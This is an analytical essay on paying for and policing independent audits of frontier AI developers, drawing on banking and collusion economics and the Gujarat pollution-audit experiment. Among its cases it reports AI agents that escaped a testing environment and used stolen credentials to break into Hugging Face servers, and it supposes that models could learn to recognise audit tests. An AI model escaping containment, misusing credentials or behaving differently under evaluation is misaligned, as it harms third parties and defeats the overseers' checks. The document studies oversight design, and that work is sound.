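A delegate on a flat fee has no such incentive. *The Optimal Size of a Bank* (Cerasi and Daltung, 1995) finds that selling shares to outsiders doesn't provide it either. Adding loans strengthens the owner's incentive to monitor only if the bank has borrowed its money. If it has sold shares instead, the owner keeps the same fraction of any gain however many loans the bank makes.

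The delegate shouldn't carry every risk. Diamond argues that banks should avoid or hedge risks that monitoring can't reduce, such as changes in interest rates, because these can ruin a careful banker and don't give bankers a reason to be more careful. By the same logic, an auditor shouldn't have to compensate payers for harm that auditing couldn't have prevented, such as harm from changes the developer made after the audit.

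### Checking the delegate

In Diamond's original model, the delegate, a banker, faced unlimited penalties such as lost time and reputation. Krasa and Villamil found unlimited penalties hard to justify in *Monitoring the Monitor* (1990). In their model, depositors can check the delegate at a cost, just as the delegate can check the borrowers. Depositors check only when the delegate pays less than it promised, and they then take whatever it has.

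Every depositor has to check a delegate that defaults, so the duplication can return, and a bigger delegate costs more to check because there are more loans to examine. But Krasa and Villamil prove that the chance of a default falls exponentially as the number of independent borrowers grows, while the cost of a check rises only in proportion to that number. The average cost of checking the delegate therefore falls towards zero.

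Suppose each of Diamond's borrowers owes the delegate $1.15 million, the delegate owes its depositors $1.06 million per loan, and checking a loan costs each depositor $200. The delegate defaults only if more than 60 per cent of the loans go bad.

| Loans | Chance that the delegate defaults | Cost of a check for each depositor | Average cost of all checks, per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67% | $1,000 | $67,000 |
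| 10 | 0.09% | $2,000 | $17,000 |
| 20 | 0.0015% | $4,000 | $600 |

Ordinary loans are certain to be the best contract only when there are enough borrowers. Krasa and Villamil give an example with two projects, each of which earns nothing 40 per cent of the time and otherwise earns 1 or 2 with equal odds. If each borrower owes 1 and the delegate has promised 0.7 per project, the delegate can pay in full only when both projects succeed, so it defaults 64 per cent of the time. A contract that collects 2 from projects that earn 2, and nothing from the others, reduces this to 49 per cent.

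Their model also assumes that a check informs only the person who paid for it. If the result could become public, nobody would need to monitor the monitor. Krasa and Villamil quote Diamond's remark that banks typically don't announce what they learn "or serve an auditor's function". A published audit differs from a bank loan in this respect, but publication removes the need to monitor the auditor only if readers can verify the evidence. Auditors of frontier models usually publish an opinion, while the developer keeps most of the evidence confidential.

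### Limits to growth

Cerasi and Daltung explain why making more loans doesn't always make a bank cheaper to trust, and so why one bank doesn't make every loan. A banker can examine only so many borrowers, so a larger bank needs employees, and the owner must check that they do their work. The employees don't bother to monitor borrowers if the owner never checks, but the owner has no reason to check if they always monitor. In practice both make some effort, part of it duplicated. As the bank grows, supervision takes up more of the owner's time until further growth isn't worthwhile. An audit firm has the same problem, because clients hire it for the judgment of its senior people, but junior staff do much of the work.

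Winton's *Don't Put All Your Eggs in One Basket?* (1999) adds two objections to diversification. A bank that expands into an unfamiliar industry may monitor it badly, and if loans are risky enough, diversifying can make the bank more likely to fail. For example, if any single bad loan would ruin Diamond's bank, it fails 20 per cent of the time with one loan and 36 per cent of the time with two. Similarly, an AI model auditor that diversifies into chip records or data-centre security could audit them badly. If one large claim would bankrupt the auditor, taking on more clients could also make it more likely to fail.

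Diamond notes that in reality borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. Suppose the six borrowers in the earlier table each still have a 20 per cent chance of failing, but half of that risk comes from a shock that hits all six at once. The cost of monitoring and delegation then rises from $59,000 per loan to about $180,000, and using a bank saves only about $20,000 per loan, compared with $141,000 when the risks are independent.

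### How well the theory fits an AI auditor

Before a team can answer any question about a training run, it has to learn how the developer's systems work, negotiate access and reconstruct the run's history. Sharing one audit saves a second team from repeating this work.

The more the payers' questions differ, the less of the work they can share. Suppose that $2 million of a $3.2 million audit is common groundwork and $1.2 million goes on one payer's own questions. A shared auditor can then serve 12 payers for $16.4 million, compared with $38.4 million for separate audits. If only $0.5 million is common, the shared audit costs $32.9 million. Sharing therefore saves $22 million in the first case and $5.5 million in the second, and it is better than separate audits only if keeping the auditor honest costs less than that.

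Differences between payers can also be useful. A shared auditor that sees what a developer tells both investors and regulators could catch contradictions, if the payers let it compare the reports and disclose what it finds.

The theory fits the auditor's incentives much less well. A bank that monitors badly will eventually fail to pay its depositors, who will notice. An auditor normally promises an opinion rather than a sum of money, and the people paying for it can't tell a careless clean opinion from a careful one by reading it. Without a default to show them when to check the auditor, they would have to re-examine some audits at random or wait for an accident that may never happen. An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities is closer to Diamond's bank, since it loses money if it overlooks a danger that later leads to a claim.

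Sharing an auditor can save money even when there are few clients. Six companies signed the White House accord, and in Diamond's example six independent loans achieve about 70 per cent of the possible saving. However, the risks in auditing frontier AI are probably far from independent. Developers use similar training methods, and an auditor is likely to use similar tests on all their models. If models learn to recognise those tests, the auditor may be wrong about every client at once.

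Narayanan's *Banks as Information Producers* describes a theory closer to auditing, from a 1984 paper by Ramakrishnan and Thakor. In it, a group of specialists certifies the quality of borrowers. Each specialist's information is imprecise, but the errors are independent, so they tend to cancel out when the group pools its findings across many loans. The auditor doesn't have to lend money in this version, but the errors must be independent, and those of AI auditors working from the same tests and documents won't be. Payers who share the cost of an audit might therefore do better to hire two smaller teams with different methods than one large team, even though the two would duplicate some of the groundwork.

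### Private auditors

The accord relies on private auditors whom the developers hire. Two of the main bills before Congress in December 2026 also rely on private bodies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under both, independent verification organisations would do the checking and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

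Anthropic has proposed something similar. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft in which evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. The developer may pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of the most serious kinds, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. This would give the government the most important results without having to repeat the audit. But an investor or a foreign government would still depend on whatever the developer or the department chose to disclose.

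*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying government staff to run the tests. It argues that adequate tests don't exist yet, and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to develop them. It says the best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

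The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) agrees that methods are missing, and criticises a proposed federal framework for requiring outside audits that rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The lack of methods hampers government testers as much as private ones, so it favours private auditors only if competition produces better tests faster. Competing firms would also duplicate spending on test development, but because their methods would differ, they would be less likely to all miss the same danger.

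### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, often before release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would give CAISI a legal basis and funding to evaluate models. It would also have developers publish safety frameworks and set up a system of independent verification, combining public and private checks.

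A government that tests a model for its own use is checking directly, so it doesn't have to worry that an outside auditor is protecting a client. It can also bring in people who know classified facts about weapons or cyberattacks, which a private firm may be unable to do. But when anyone else relies on the result, the government becomes a delegate with its own interests. It may want to use the model itself or to see the country's AI companies succeed.

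Developers may also influence the process. The June 2026 executive order asked them to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by two members of Congress. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Tech Policy Press) argues that a working group designed with the companies under review isn't independent enough, and that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

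If Britain and the United States both test the same model, they pay twice for much of the same work. They could divide the tests, with one taking biology and the other cybersecurity, for example. Each would then have to trust the other's results, which is the delegation problem again. Sharing is easier when a government publishes its findings, as the British institute does with some of its research. Other payers can then use them for free, although the institute chooses its topics to suit the British government.

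### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself and that Americans' safety shouldn't depend on a company's promise.

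*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar examiners and cites as precedents the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories and the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants.

Evaluators who stay on site make repeated checks cheaper because they learn the developer's systems only once. If that groundwork costs $2 million and the questions for each check cost $1.2 million, five separate audits cost $16 million, while a permanent team could do the same work for $8 million. The team is also more likely to hear about failed runs and unreleased models that the developer would not have mentioned to a visitor. But if its members spend years alongside the developer's staff, they may come to see things as the company does.

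The table compares the three forms as they exist or as their sponsors propose them.

| | Private auditor | Government tester | Government evaluators on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | White House accord | British institute, CAISI | SAFE AI Act draft |
| First to receive the results | The company and its board committee | The government | The government |
| When models face tests | Not specified | Often before release | Before internal use and before release |
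| Power to stop a release | No | No, where testing is voluntary | Yes, through the Commerce Secretary |
| Can check investors' milestones | Yes, if the contract includes them | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A government worried about secret or unreleased models has good reason to prefer its own evaluators on site, because a private auditor may never hear of such models and can't stop a release. Investors can't rely on those evaluators, because they have no duty to check a revenue forecast or a milestone and may not be free to discuss what they find. An investor with a large stake and an unusual question should probably hire its own expert. Insurers and customers with smaller stakes and similar questions have the most to gain from sharing an auditor.

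The SAFE AI Act wouldn't help any of them soon. The power to halt dangerous models would come into effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed the law in January 2027, those measures wouldn't start until the middle of 2028.

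## Keeping the auditor honest

An auditor can hide a problem without being exposed by a default, so the payer needs another way to keep it honest. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, distinguish three problems: the auditor may do too little work, agree with the developer to hide what it finds, or threaten an honest developer with a false accusation. Their paper deals with the second, which economists call collusion.

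### Why both sides gain from hiding a finding

Jean Tirole wrote the first model of this problem in 1986. In his model, a payer hires a supervisor to learn something about an agent, and the agent can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) presents a simple later version in which the supervisor finds either proof or nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it by claiming to have found nothing.

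Suppose, as before, that a developer gains $50 million from a false milestone claim and faces a $12.5 million penalty if caught. Once the auditor has proof, the developer would pay up to $62.5 million to keep it hidden. The auditor's fee is only $1 million, so the developer could offer a bribe many times that size and both would still gain at the payer's expense.

The payer can prevent the deal by offering the auditor a reward for reporting the proof. In Suzuki's model, the reward must be at least what the bribe is worth to the auditor, which is usually less than the bribe costs the developer because secret payments are hard to arrange. If each dollar of the bribe is worth 40 cents to the auditor, a reward of $25 million is enough.

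A larger penalty for the developer makes the auditor harder to keep honest because, as Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, it also raises the bribe the developer is willing to pay. A $575 million penalty would let the payer audit only one claim in ten, but the developer would then pay up to $625 million for silence, and the auditor's reward would have to be $250 million. Kofman and Lawarrée find that maximum deterrence isn't desirable even if punishments are unlimited and audits are free.

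An auditor who would earn 25 times the fee for finding a false claim has a strong reason to report one even when the claim is true. Suzuki's model rules this out by assuming that nobody can falsify proof, but an auditor of an AI training run could produce a failure by running a poor test.

The developer can reward an auditor for colluding without offering cash, by renewing its contract, buying other services from the same firm or hiring its staff. Collusion can also happen before the auditor has found anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, include a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. For an AI audit, the equivalent might be a contract that leaves out the riskiest models. This is harder to punish than hiding a finding, because everything in the auditor's report can be true.

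### When a second auditor is worth adding

Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model has two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money and never collude. The best contract may include random external audits. An outside auditor whom a frontier AI developer chooses and pays doesn't fit the model's description of an external auditor. A government tester or an expert whom the payer hires would be closer.

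A second audit has to be likely enough to make collusion unprofitable. Suppose the first auditor would lose business worth $100 million if an honest second auditor exposed it, and the payer orders a second audit after 20 per cent of clean reports. Hiding a finding then costs the first auditor $20 million on average. The developer will now pay a bribe of at most $50 million, because the bribe protects it only 80 per cent of the time. The auditor values that bribe at 40 cents on the dollar, or $20 million, so neither side gains from a deal.

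These second audits cost $3.2 million each, or $0.64 million when averaged over all clean reports. If a hidden finding costs the payer $50 million, they are worthwhile when more than about 1.3 per cent of clean reports would otherwise hide one. If the auditor has only $10 million to lose, the payer would have to repeat 71 per cent of the clean audits, which raises the average to $2.3 million per clean report. The second audits are then worthwhile only if more than 4.6 per cent of clean reports would otherwise hide a finding.

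The payer may have no incorruptible auditor, and a corruptible second auditor seems to need a third to watch it. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 model, two auditors police each other, which avoids this endless chain. Both examine the developer and report at the same time. If their reports differ, the payer rewards the one with proof and punishes the other. The developer can spend at most $62.5 million on bribes, or about $31 million on each auditor. If the reward and the punishment are both worth $35 million, each auditor does better by telling the truth. If both are honest, the payer never pays the reward.

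Two full audits are expensive, and the arrangement fails if the auditors can talk to each other and agree to lie. Repeated dealings make such an agreement more likely. Kofman and Lawarrée think a payer with a very large pool of auditors can reasonably expect to keep them apart. Frontier AI has no such pool, and its evaluators often know one another.

The payer could save money by sending the second auditor only some of the time, after the first has submitted a report. Kofman and Lawarrée find that, for reasonable rewards and punishments, this doesn't stop collusion if the auditors always know who came first, or if they never do. The payer has to sometimes tell the second auditor that another came first, without letting the developer know when. An auditor who knows that a colleague has already lied can collect a reward for exposing the lie, so will demand a bribe too large for the developer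 to pay on top of the first.

### How many clients an auditor needs

An auditor can have a reason to hide a finding even if the developer offers nothing extra, because a bad report may cost it a client. Suppose an auditor has n clients who all pay the same. If it reports a bad finding about one of them, that client leaves and n − 1 remain. If it hides the finding, it keeps all n clients unless someone catches it, and then it loses all of them. If c is the chance of being caught, honesty pays when

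n − 1 ≥ (1 − c) × n, or equivalently c ≥ 1/n.

The last column of the table shows how the answer changes if only half of the clients leave an auditor that someone has caught.

| Number of equal clients | Chance of being caught needed for honesty | If a caught auditor loses only half its clients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% |
| 12 | 8% | 17% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% |

A large auditor is easier to keep honest because it has more to lose. In Diamond's bank, size helps for a different reason: losses on independent loans average out.

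The illustration assumes that only one client has something to hide. Suppose instead that three of an auditor's six clients have serious problems, and that the auditor has a 20 per cent chance of being caught if it hides one. That chance is enough to keep the auditor honest while it has six clients. After it reports two of the problems, it has four clients left and would report the third only if the chance were at least 25 per cent. Developers may well share the same faults, so an auditor could be least honest about the most important problems.

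It also assumes that the other clients don't mind a bad report about one of them. If they prefer a lenient auditor, an honest report may drive several of them away. If it drives away three of six clients, honesty is in the auditor's interest only if a dishonest report has at least a 50 per cent chance of being caught. But some clients may want a strict auditor because investors and customers will take its reports more seriously.

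Catching a dishonest auditor is harder than the formula suggests. An honest auditor with an 80 per cent detection rate misses one false report in five, so a missed problem doesn't prove dishonesty. Someone has to show that the auditor knew about the problem, and the evidence is mostly in the auditor's notes and messages.

Finally, an audit firm's interests may differ from those of the people who do its audits. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the failure of Enron, a client that had provided only about 1 per cent of the firm's revenue. By the formula, even a small chance of being caught should have kept the firm careful, but the partners who handled Enron's account had far more at stake in that client than the firm did.

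### Limits on income from one client

Some audit rules limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Under Britain's ethical standard for financial auditors, a firm must give up a listed client that is expected to regularly bring in more than 10 per cent of the firm's fees. The limit for other clients is 15 per cent. In the illustration, an auditor is better off being honest if the chance of being caught is at least as high as the client's share of the auditor's income, so with a 10 per cent limit, a 10 per cent chance is enough.

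An auditor that earned equally from the six companies in the White House accord, and from nobody else, would get about 17 per cent of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15 per cent limit and ten to meet the 10 per cent limit. If two specialist auditors divided the six companies equally, each would get a third of its income from each client. More competition among auditors would therefore make each auditor more dependent on individual clients.

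An auditor can also meet the limits by taking on other work. An auditor that earns $1 million from each of the six companies could add $4 million from, say, cybersecurity certificates for banks, and each AI company would then provide 10 per cent of its income. This makes the auditor more honest only if the banks would also leave an auditor that hid a finding about an AI company. A strict limit would exclude new specialist firms, since a firm's first client provides all of its income. A regulator might reasonably start with a looser limit and tighten it as the market grows.

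### The Gujarat experiment

Much of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. Audit firms could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, their teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could ban a firm for false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, and plants and auditors told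 the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–$300.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others joined a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
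- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors hadn't expected these checks. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

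| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that were within the limit but not suspiciously low. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but the surplus of readings just below the limit shows that some continued.

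Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reform. So the improvement didn't come only from choosing better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reform were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the difference was in water pollution, with no clear difference in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the effect, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

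The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This matches how the regulator used its powers, threatening closure or cutting off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was only slightly over. Better reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences.

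Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though the estimate rests mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm from pollution. They introduced the first three parts of the reform together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants in the reform jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors could simply pocket higher pay if nothing else changed, and plants would still want to hire lenient auditors if repeat checks were the only reform.

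### Repeat checks when experts are rare

The colleges that repeated the pollution readings were convenient checkers because they had the equipment and skills, and they weren't competing for the work, since they audited a different class of plant. They measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors. But Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over time if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

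An AI audit is much harder to repeat. The second team needs the same confidential access, and the developer may have changed the model since the first audit. Two honest teams can also reach different conclusions. Tying an auditor's pay to agreement with a second team on a broad judgment, such as whether a model's risk is low, would be unfair and might encourage auditors to give the answer they expect from others. A bonus for agreement makes more sense for narrower results, such as the score on a fixed test of a saved model.

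With only six developers, repeating 20 per cent of audits means about one repeat a year. If a lottery picks one of the six annual audits, an audit with a hidden finding has a 17 per cent chance of being repeated. This is just enough to deter an auditor with six equal clients, but only if the second team always exposes the concealment. If the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chance of exposure falls to 13 per cent, and the auditor gains by hiding the finding.

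Partial checks may be a better use of scarce experts. A second team could rerun a few tests chosen after the audit, interview some of the same staff, or compare the auditor's working notes with the final report. If a partial check costs $0.3 million, checking all six audits costs $1.8 million, less than one full repeat. Each check then needs only a one-in-six chance of exposing a hidden finding. Partial checks require auditors to keep their notes and developers to keep the model version the auditors tested.

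Random assignment is also more expensive for AI, because each new auditor has to repeat the groundwork. If the groundwork makes up $2 million of a $3.2 million audit, assigning a new auditor every year costs $9.6 million over three years, while keeping the same one costs $5.6 million. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. A random draw still prevents the developer from choosing the auditor, although it is less useful if only two firms qualify.

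The biggest difference may be that Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant, while the accord gives no regulator that power. A more honest audit would better inform the company's board, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect the company to change its conduct if nobody acts on the findings.

### Remedies proposed for AI

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. One of several ways they propose to achieve this is to find other payers, which they say needs urgent study. The money could come from a levy on developers, as long as someone else chooses the auditor and sets the fee. At $1 million per audit, a fund for six audits a year would need $6 million annually plus its running costs. The objection is that whoever runs the fund becomes the client. A government might want its national companies to do well, and an insurer might care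 only about the harms it covers. The developer would also keep control of the auditor's access.

They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. This is the cheapest remedy because the firms already have the information, though it may reveal some commercial terms. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An investor who learns that an auditor gets 40 per cent of its income from one developer can give the report less weight, but can't replace the auditor.

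Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between developers and auditors. An auditor who hopes to join a developer next month has a reason to please it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging former colleagues' work or even their own. But expertise goes unused during the wait. In a young field, people who have recently worked on frontier models are often the best qualified to audit them, so a long wait could leave auditors more independent but less able to find problems. A shorter wait, combined with a permanent ban on auditing one's own work, would keep more of that expertise available.

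Brundage and colleagues also propose an overseer of auditors, modelled on the public board that inspects audits of American listed companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors would need much the same skills and access as the auditors, which makes it expensive and creates another place from which secrets could leak. Withdrawing accreditation, its main threat, may also be hard to carry out. If only three firms can audit frontier models, banning one removes a third of them, so developers and regulators would both press for leniency. An auditor that expects to stay in business after being caught has less reason to be honest, as the last column of the table of clients shows.

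Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant private access under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A standard contract could fix the auditor's minimum access and its right to publish, and require the developer to explain publicly why it dismissed an auditor. American listed companies already have to report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. Standard contracts would be less flexible, however, and terms written for today's models may not suit next year's. Developers could also choose the most lenient auditor willing to sign.

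The Gujarat experiment suggests adopting several of these measures together. Developers will probably accept disclosure most readily, but it does the least to change an auditor's incentives. Having an independent fund choose the auditor and an overseer check some of the work would come closer to the reform that Duflo and colleagues tested.

### What the accord leaves open

The White House accord includes none of these safeguards. Desai criticises it for not specifying who is qualified to conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could therefore later audit them. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and face independent quality reviews.

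Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain business from rules that favour accredited firms. That is a reason to be cautious about the remedies, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. Desai acknowledges that conventional assurance firms don't automatically have the technical skills for this work, and that a very expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

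The gap matters more now because the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and the first contracts may determine what "independent" means in practice. Before relying on an audit, a payer should at least find out what share of the auditor's income comes from the developer, whether the auditor advised on the controls it is testing, and who can stop it from publishing.

### OpenAI, METR and the staff who talk to auditors

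An honest auditor can still miss a problem if the developer's staff are afraid to talk. This concern arose in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case is about contact with an outside evaluator, and the two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired them.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details.

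In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged it to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

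OpenAI rejects this account. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't publicly specify what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A developer needs to control sensitive information, and it won't give auditors deep access if it can't. But employees who don't know what they're allowed to say will tend to say too little, which lowers an audit's detection rate even if the auditor doesn't collude. If the risk of dismissal reduces the rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the auditor misses twice as many false reports.

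The developer and the auditor could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before the audit begins, on what staff may share and through which channel. The agreement would protect staff who followed it from being dismissed for talking to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues make a related proposal for legal protection of good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established practices. Such protection might shelter careless leaks. A neutral person with access to the evidence, such as an overseer's inspector, could decide disputed cases, since neither the developer nor the dismissed employee can do so credibly alone.

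## Rationing a small pool of qualified experts

Second audits, overseer inspections and on-site evaluations all rely on the same small group of experts. A payer with plenty of money may be unable to hire any of them, and one that does may take them away from a more important audit.

### How many auditors there are

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. By their rough figures, METR had 21–50 staff and Apollo Research 15–20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had far less. So a large part of the pool works for governments and isn't for hire.

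Many staff at evaluators do research or management instead of audits. If an evaluator has 30 staff and a third of them carry out audits for 40 weeks a year, it has 400 expert-weeks to sell. At an invented rate of $10,000 per expert-week, a $1 million audit uses 100 of them.

Funding for AI evaluation is growing faster than the supply of qualified people. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. If their combined investment, at least $400 million a year, all went to auditors at $10,000 a week, it would pay for about 1,000 people, several times the number that Brundage and colleagues counted.

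With the accord's hiring deadline weeks away, two of the six companies have named outside evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. As of early December, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX don't appear to have named anyone.

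METR is on both lists. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has a six-person team at Anthropic and that the company can't veto its findings. Putting a team of that size at each of the six companies would take 36 people, which may be as many as METR employed in January.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, and too little independence and authority, for the job. But a small organisation can cover several companies if it asks them all the same question. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR (2026) assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. It would have needed many more people to examine their security, training records and safeguards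 as well.

### Europe's exemption for missing auditors

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows for the shortage. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, including after release, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the EU's AI Office as one possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

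Without an exemption, a developer could break the Code only because every qualified auditor was busy. But a developer that wants to avoid an audit can qualify for the exemption by starting its search late, offering a low fee or insisting on terms that no auditor would accept. The exemption also weakens demand when the market needs new auditors, because an excused developer doesn't pay for the work that would train them.

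The think tank interface's *Position Statement* proposes a stricter version, in which outside assessment is the default and a developer is exempt only if a four-week search finds nobody qualified. Guaranteed demand would encourage new organisations to enter the market. But a search that begins a month before release will find auditors already booked, so the rule would also need to set an early start date for the search, along with a realistic minimum fee.

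The demand may be manageable. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected the obligations to cover only about 5–15 companies, according to their statement on the website *AI Act Documents*. If each company needs one audit a year and each audit takes 100 expert-weeks, the total is 500–1,500 expert-weeks a year, which one to four evaluators of the size described above could supply. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but couldn't immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted the highest. A developer that can't find anyone to do a basic audit should therefore have to show how it searched for an auditor.

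### The scarcity price

When auditors are scarce, their fee no longer measures the cost of an audit. Suppose three payers want audits from an evaluator that charges $10,000 a week.

| Audit | Loss averted | Expert-weeks | Fee | Loss averted per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | 200 | $2 million | $300,000 |
| B | $50 million | 200 | $2 million | $250,000 |
| C | $9 million | 100 | $1 million | $90,000 |

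With 500 weeks available, the evaluator should do all three. With only 400, it should do A and B and refuse C, even though C is worth nine times its fee, because making room for C would mean dropping B and letting a $50 million loss happen. Even if the evaluator could do half of B and avert half the loss, doing C would mean losing $25 million to gain $9 million.

The scarcity price of an audit is the value of the best other audit the same experts could do. For C, it is $50 million, or $25 million if the evaluator can halve B. For A, it is only $9 million, because the experts would otherwise do C.

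An evaluator that takes bookings in the order they arrive can easily get this wrong. If C books first, only 300 weeks remain, and A and B no longer both fit. Higher fees would solve the problem if every payer would bear the whole loss itself. At slightly more than $90,000 a week, the payer for C would drop out, and A and B would go ahead for about $18 million each. But suppose B protects the public, and a regulator with only $5 million to spend is paying for it. The regulator can offer only $25,000 a week, so the investor who wants C will outbid it.

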